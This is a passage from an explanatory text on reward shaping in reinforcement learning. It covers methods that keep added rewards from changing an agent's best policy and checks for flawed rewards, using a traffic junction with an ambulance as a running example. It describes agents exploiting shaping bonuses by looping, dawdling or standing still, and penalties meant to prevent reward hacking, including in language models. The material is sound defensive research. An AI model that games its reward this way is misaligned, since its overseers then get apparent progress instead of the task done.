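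The original tests had used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried harmful advice on a 2 by 2 grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of γ = 0.3 and an expert who gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, repeatedly stepping away and back earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10, more than the 1 earned by moving to the goal. The agent with the converted reward never settled on the short route, even with more exploration.

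Adding the current potential back before choosing an action restores the guarantee, and the corrected agent found the short route. But it learned more slowly than an unshaped agent, even when the advice was good, because Φ keeps changing after the agent has received its reward. Suppose a recommended action's Q-value rose by 1 when its potential was −1. If the potential has since fallen to −3, adding it back lowers the Q-value by 3, leaving it 2 lower than it would have been without any advice.

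### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed a simpler method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from r only. Separately, it learns a function A, which estimates the future advice reward from each action. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The factor ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0.

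In the junction example, releasing the cars has a Q-value of 30 and releasing the ambulance has a Q-value of 20. If the advice adds 15 to the ambulance's value, the total is at first 35, so the controller releases the ambulance. Once ξ drops below two thirds, it releases the cars. With C = 300, this happens after about 100 episodes, and after 300 episodes the advice has no influence.

PIES found the short route on the 2 by 2 grid despite the harmful advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unshaped agent on the larger grid and the pole task, where ξ reached 0 after 100 and 200 episodes respectively. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice, setting it on the small grid to 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't do the same. After ξ reaches 0, the agent also needs enough training on the base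 reward alone to unlearn any bad habits.

### Paying the bonus back

Another way to neutralise an added reward is to give it to the agent and subtract it later. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) develops this method for *intrinsic motivation*, rewards that a program generates to make an agent explore. These rewards often depend on everything the agent has done so far, so they can't be expressed as a potential over states.

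Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) gives the agent the added reward as usual until the last step of the episode. On that step it subtracts all the added reward the agent has received, scaled up to offset the discounting. If γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode, the amount subtracted on the third step is 1/0.81 + 1/0.9 = 2.35. Discounted back to the start, this equals 1.9, the discounted total of the two bonuses.

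The proof requires episodes that end and an added reward that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. OntoDeM's efficiency rate meets the second condition because it compares values just before and just after an action. A controller that clears ten vehicles one by one would still receive the 2.93 in added reward, but it would lose all of it at the end of the simulation.

A large penalty at the end can mislead the agent while it is still learning, because it makes the final states look bad and the early ones look good. A normalised version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final penalty is close to zero on average.

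In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues generalised the method to charges at any later time. The only conditions on the timing are that the agent pays back each bonus exactly once, and never before receiving it. They proved that this family, generalised reward matching (GRM), covers exactly the potential-based rewards that preserve the optimal policy. In the simplest version, the agent pays each bonus back after D steps:

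f′ₜ = fₜ − fₜ₋D / γᴰ

They tested both methods on DoorKey, a small grid puzzle in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The agent earned 1 at the goal and an exploration bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a position within an episode. This bonus encourages dawdling. Waiting one more step on a square earns α/(n + 1) and delays the goal, which costs at most 1 − γ. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting pays until the agent has spent four steps there. The results for this setting were:

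| Added reward | Training steps until the agent reliably reached the goal | Average steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | Never | 635 |
| PBIM, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

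The agent with the plain bonus learned to reach the goal but took far longer routes than necessary. Subtracting the bonus after awarding it shortened the routes, and subtracting it sooner shortened them more. PBIM's routes stayed long even though its optimal policy is the shortest route, because the agent takes a long time to connect a bonus with a subtraction hundreds of steps later. The delay also has a benefit, because an agent that learns too early that the bonuses have no net value stops exploring before it has solved the puzzle.

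In a second test, the agent had to walk along a cliff to a goal. It never arrived with a curiosity bonus or with unnormalised PBIM. With normalised PBIM, it did as well as an agent without a bonus. On a longer cliff, the agent with normalised PBIM earned significantly more than the one without a bonus, but none of the agents learned a stable route.

### Trimming only the harmful part

These methods fared badly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent must perform long sequences of actions before it scores at all. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, started from an agent with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar screens and added each method in turn:

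- **PBIM:** Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99. Paying back an early bonus of 1 at the end would therefore cost about 10¹⁹. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still, and never scored.
- **GRM:** The best delay was a single step, but the agent still scored significantly less than with the plain bonus.
- **PIES:** The researchers adapted it to fade the bonus itself, down to 0 halfway through training. The agent did well at first, then declined as the bonus ran out, and never recovered.

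Their own method, ADOPS, keeps the bonus unless it would change which actions look best. The agent maintains separate value estimates for the base reward and the bonus. From these, the program computes

c = V_r(s) − Q_r(s, a) + V_f(s) − γV_f(s′) − f

where the subscripts r and f mark estimates for the base reward and the added reward. If the action is worse than the current policy under r, the program adds c to the bonus whenever c is negative, minus a tiny constant so that the action stays strictly worse. If the action is at least as good as the current policy, the program adds c whenever c is positive.

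At the junction, the current policy releases the cars, which has a base value of 30, while releasing the ambulance has a base value of 20. If no bonuses follow later, a bonus of 5 for releasing the ambulance gives c = 30 − 20 − 5 = 5, so the program leaves the bonus unchanged. A bonus of 15 gives c = −5, so the program cuts it to just under 10. Releasing the ambulance is then worth just under 30, so the cars still go first.

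ADOPS can therefore keep added rewards that are harmless but not potential-based. For example, PBIM cancels an added reward that copies the base reward, even though doubling the base reward doesn't change the best policy. ADOPS also works without episodes and with bonuses that depend on later actions.

Its proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training doesn't end at a policy that a small change would clearly improve. Early in training the estimates are poor, and the correction preserves whatever ranking they give, even a wrong one. A variant called ADOPES therefore phases the correction in gradually. Over 20 runs each, all versions of ADOPS scored significantly higher than PIES, and ADOPES also beat the plain bonus (p = 0.038). That last result is modest evidence, since the researchers compared several versions in only one game.

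### Learning how much weight each reward deserves

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the program decide how far to trust the added reward. They train the agent on

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a)

where z is a learned weight for each state and action. Training alternates between two levels. On the lower level, the agent improves its policy under the weighted sum. On the upper level, the program adjusts z to increase the base return of the resulting policy. If an added reward encourages actions that later earn more base reward, its weight rises. If it encourages actions that earn less, its weight falls and can become negative, which turns bad advice into a warning.

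The difficult part is estimating how a change in z will change the policy. Hu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an extra input, so the program can measure the policy's response directly. The second traces the effect of z through the latest policy update, and the third through all earlier updates as well. The approximations differ in accuracy and in the amount of computation they need.

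In one experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and received −1 when the pole fell. The added reward was 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leaned. This is good advice, and the methods used it. In another experiment, the added rewards were harmful. The methods learned to ignore them, and in some tests turned them into useful ones.

This approach would suit an ontology whose importance weights are only guesses, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. It also needs some base reward to learn from. If the agent never reaches the goal, every choice of z gives a base return of 0, and the upper level can't distinguish good advice from bad. Bahrpeyma describes a 2023 extension that learns the whole reward function instead of the weights. The same work reports tasks where potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse.

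### Using the knowledge outside the reward

An ontology can guide an agent without contributing any reward. Some of these uses leave the best policy alone, and others restrict it:

| Where the knowledge goes | Traffic example | Can it change the best attainable policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Q-values | Start Switch at a higher value when an ambulance is waiting | No, if the agent keeps exploring |
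| Exploration | Try Switch more often when an ambulance is waiting | No, if the agent still tries the other actions |
| Extra state features | Tell the controller which vehicles are ambulances | Yes, for the better, because the controller can tell more situations apart |
| A mask on actions | Forbid Switch while an ambulance is crossing | Yes, if the best policy needs a forbidden action |
| A constraint | Keep the average wait of ambulances below 20 seconds | Yes, and this is the purpose |

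Wardenga, Kovriguina and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graph Injection for Reinforcement Learning*, tested extra state features in seven grid puzzles from MiniGrid, the collection that includes DoorKey, without changing the reward. They wrote an ontology of rooms, doors, keys, colours and cells, and generated a knowledge graph for each puzzle. A program converted each entry in the graph into a list of numbers, so that related entries had similar lists. At each step, it looked up the agent's cell and gave the agent the numbers for nearby entries along with its normal view.

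On average, across all the puzzles and ten runs of each, the agents with the graph needed about half as many training steps as an ordinary deep Q-network to reach the highest reward, and about a third as many in the hardest puzzles. The researchers had tuned the settings for the ordinary network and not for their own method, so the tuning didn't favour the graph.

The comparison favours the graph in one respect, because the ordinary agent sees only a limited area in front of it, while the graph describes the whole puzzle, including objects out of view. The gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from its organisation as an ontology. Researchers could test this by giving another agent the full map as a plain grid of numbers.

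In *SymDQN*, Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025) tested a mask that removes every action whose predicted immediate reward is more than 0.5 below the best available. Their agent moves around a grid of 25 cells and collects shapes. A cross gives a reward of 1, a circle −1 and a square 0. Logical rules help one part of the program to recognise the shapes, and another part learns to predict the reward for each. The researchers switched the mask on only after training.

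They also tried an "action reasoner", a rule applied during training that pushes the Q-values into the same order as the immediate rewards. After 250 rounds of training, the averages over five runs were:

| Agent | Share of the maximum score | Share of circles collected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.64 | 10% |
| With shape recognition and reward prediction | 0.66 | 8% |
| The same, with the filter | 0.71 | 0% |
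| The same, with the action reasoner | 0.53 | 0% |
| The same, with both | 0.59 | 0% |

The action reasoner hurt performance because it forces Q-values, which should include future rewards, to follow the immediate rewards. This makes the agent as short-sighted as the earlier traffic controller with γ = 0. Amador and Gierasimczuk give the example of a thin wall of circles with many crosses behind it. The agent loses 1 point by going through the wall and may gain far more on the other side, but under the rule it learns not to go through.

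The filter raised the score, but it has the same weakness. An agent facing the wall can step onto a circle for −1 or stay on empty squares for 0. The difference exceeds 0.5, so the filter always blocks the crossing. If five crosses lie behind the wall, the agent misses a net gain of 4 that the ordinary network could have learned to collect. Such walls were presumably rare in the random grids, so they hardly lowered the average score.

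A designer should therefore distinguish impossible actions from ones that only look unwise. Forbidding a traffic light to switch during its minimum green phase is harmless, because the light couldn't switch anyway. Forbidding it to switch whenever an ambulance is on the green road is riskier, because a queue on the other road may be blocking the ambulance's exit.

Constraints are useful when the experts can name an acceptable outcome but can't say how much weight one goal should have against another. In the earlier calculation, releasing the ambulance first delayed twelve cars by seven seconds each, or 84 car-seconds in total, and releasing it last delayed it by 26 seconds. With a weight of 5, the ambulance's delay counts as 130 car-seconds, so it goes first. If a wider road let nineteen cars through in the same time, their delay would total 133 car-seconds and the cars would go first. If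 the ambulance's wait is limited to 20 seconds, the controller has to release it first however many cars are waiting.

### Checking an added reward by experiment

Before training on r + f, a designer can find out whether f rewards going in circles. In a small task without discounting, a program can treat each state as a point and each move as an arrow labelled with its added reward. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, can then detect any loop with a positive total. For larger tasks, a few extra training runs give similar information:

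| Training run | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| r alone | Whether f helps at all |
| f alone | How much the agent can earn while ignoring the task |
| r + f, with f halved and doubled | Whether the behaviour depends on an arbitrary scale |
| r + f, with the importance weights shuffled among the concepts | Whether the content of the ontology matters, or any extra reward would do |

Training on f alone can't raise the return if f is potential-based. If the return rises, the increase shows how strongly f can pull the agent away from the task. In the earlier example of a bonus for entering state B, this run would reveal the endless loop.

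The designer should record the base return separately in every run that includes r. A rising shaped return with a falling base return is the clearest sign that the agent is collecting f instead of doing the task. Many training programs plot only the sum, which makes this easy to miss.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined errors in rewards for self-driving cars. They developed eight simple sanity checks for flaws in the reward function itself, and note that their insights also apply to cost functions and performance measures.

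A designer can use simple arithmetic to find flaws in a reward before any training. Suppose a car earns 1 for each kilometre, loses 100 for a crash, and earns 0 for parking. Driving then scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 100 kilometres, which allows crash rates that nobody would accept.

A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error can overfit it to one learning algorithm and its settings, as Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The reward then works well in that set-up but may fail in others.

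They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found overfitting there too. The experts typically set each reward according to how good they thought the action was in that state. But an agent maximises the sum of rewards over time, so rewards that are sensible individually can add up to the wrong task. For example, an expert might give a robot 0.8 for each step it stands next to its charging station and 1 for docking, which ends the episode. Docking is the better action, but two steps of standing nearby earn 1.6.

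Importance weights can lead to the same mistake, because experts also assign them one concept at a time. The work of Booth and colleagues gives designers a reason to retrain with a different algorithm or different settings before relying on a reward. Showing experts complete episodes and asking which one they prefer would also help, because the agent will compare complete episodes too.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

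A designer can also compare r with r + f directly. Subtracting one from the other isn't enough, because a potential-based f may be large at every step and still make no difference to the task. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first removes any potential-based part from each reward:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are random states, all independent of one another. If r is just γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every term cancels and C is 0. Adding a potential-based reward to r therefore leaves C unchanged. The program then computes the correlation ρ between the two versions of C over many possible steps, and converts it to a distance:

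distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by a potential and a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22.

EPIC can be computed without knowing how the environment works, so it is easy to use before training. But it may count steps that can never happen, such as a queue of ten cars vanishing in a second. Because EPIC is an average, a bonus on one step out of a million barely changes the correlation, even if that step is part of a loop that the agent can repeat for ever.

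STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, takes the environment's real transition probabilities into account. One version replaces each reward with

E[r + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under that reward. A potential-based f lowers V(s) by Φ(s), so it cancels here too. The program then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance limits, from above and below, how much return an agent can lose in the worst case by optimising one reward instead of the other.

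A distance near zero would support the claim that an ontology-derived term only guides learning. A large distance shows that the term has changed the task, but not whether the change is an improvement.

### Limiting a deliberate change

When an added reward is meant to change the task, the designer can't use preservation of the old optimal policy as a safeguard. The designer can instead limit how far training may move from a policy that people already trust, such as the traffic lights' current program. Laidlaw and colleagues developed this idea in *Correlated Proxies*, which defines reward hacking relative to a base policy.

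To measure the change, they divide the new policy's share of visits to each state-action pair by the base policy's share. The χ² divergence is the average of (ratio − 1)² over the base policy's visits. It is 0 if the shares are unchanged, and infinite if the new policy visits a pair that the base policy never visits.

Now suppose that the shaped reward and the designer's true objective have a correlation of ρ under the base policy. Then

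true gain ≥ [shaped gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)] / ρ

Each gain is the average improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward in question. This holds because the shaped reward can be split into a part that follows the true objective and a remainder uncorrelated with it. An agent can gain from the remainder only by changing what it visits, and the square root is the most it can gain that way.

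Some invented values for ρ = 0.8 show the effect:

| χ² divergence | Shaped gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The shaped gain rises all the way down the table. The guaranteed gain rises at first, but by the last row the policy has moved so far that it might be worse than the old lights. A designer can avoid this during training by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square root of χ².

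Developers of language models already use a similar penalty. It usually uses a different formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to measure how much the probabilities of the model's actions have changed in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing visits instead, because a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. On the highway described earlier, a car that brakes once on the ramp and stays there has made only one unusual choice, but it spends all its time in a place where human drivers rarely stop. In their experiments in four realistic settings, including training a language model on human feedback, penalising the χ² divergence of visits prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty.

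For the traffic controller, the calculation requires an estimate of ρ, which engineers could get by having experts score recordings of the current traffic lights and comparing those scores with the ontology-derived reward. The recordings would have to include enough ambulances, or the correlation would provide little information about the cases that matter most.

The penalty also limits improvement. If the current lights almost never interrupt a green phase for an ambulance, a controller that does so regularly has a high χ² divergence, even though the designer wants this. A designer can weaken the penalty in stages and check the waiting times after each stage.
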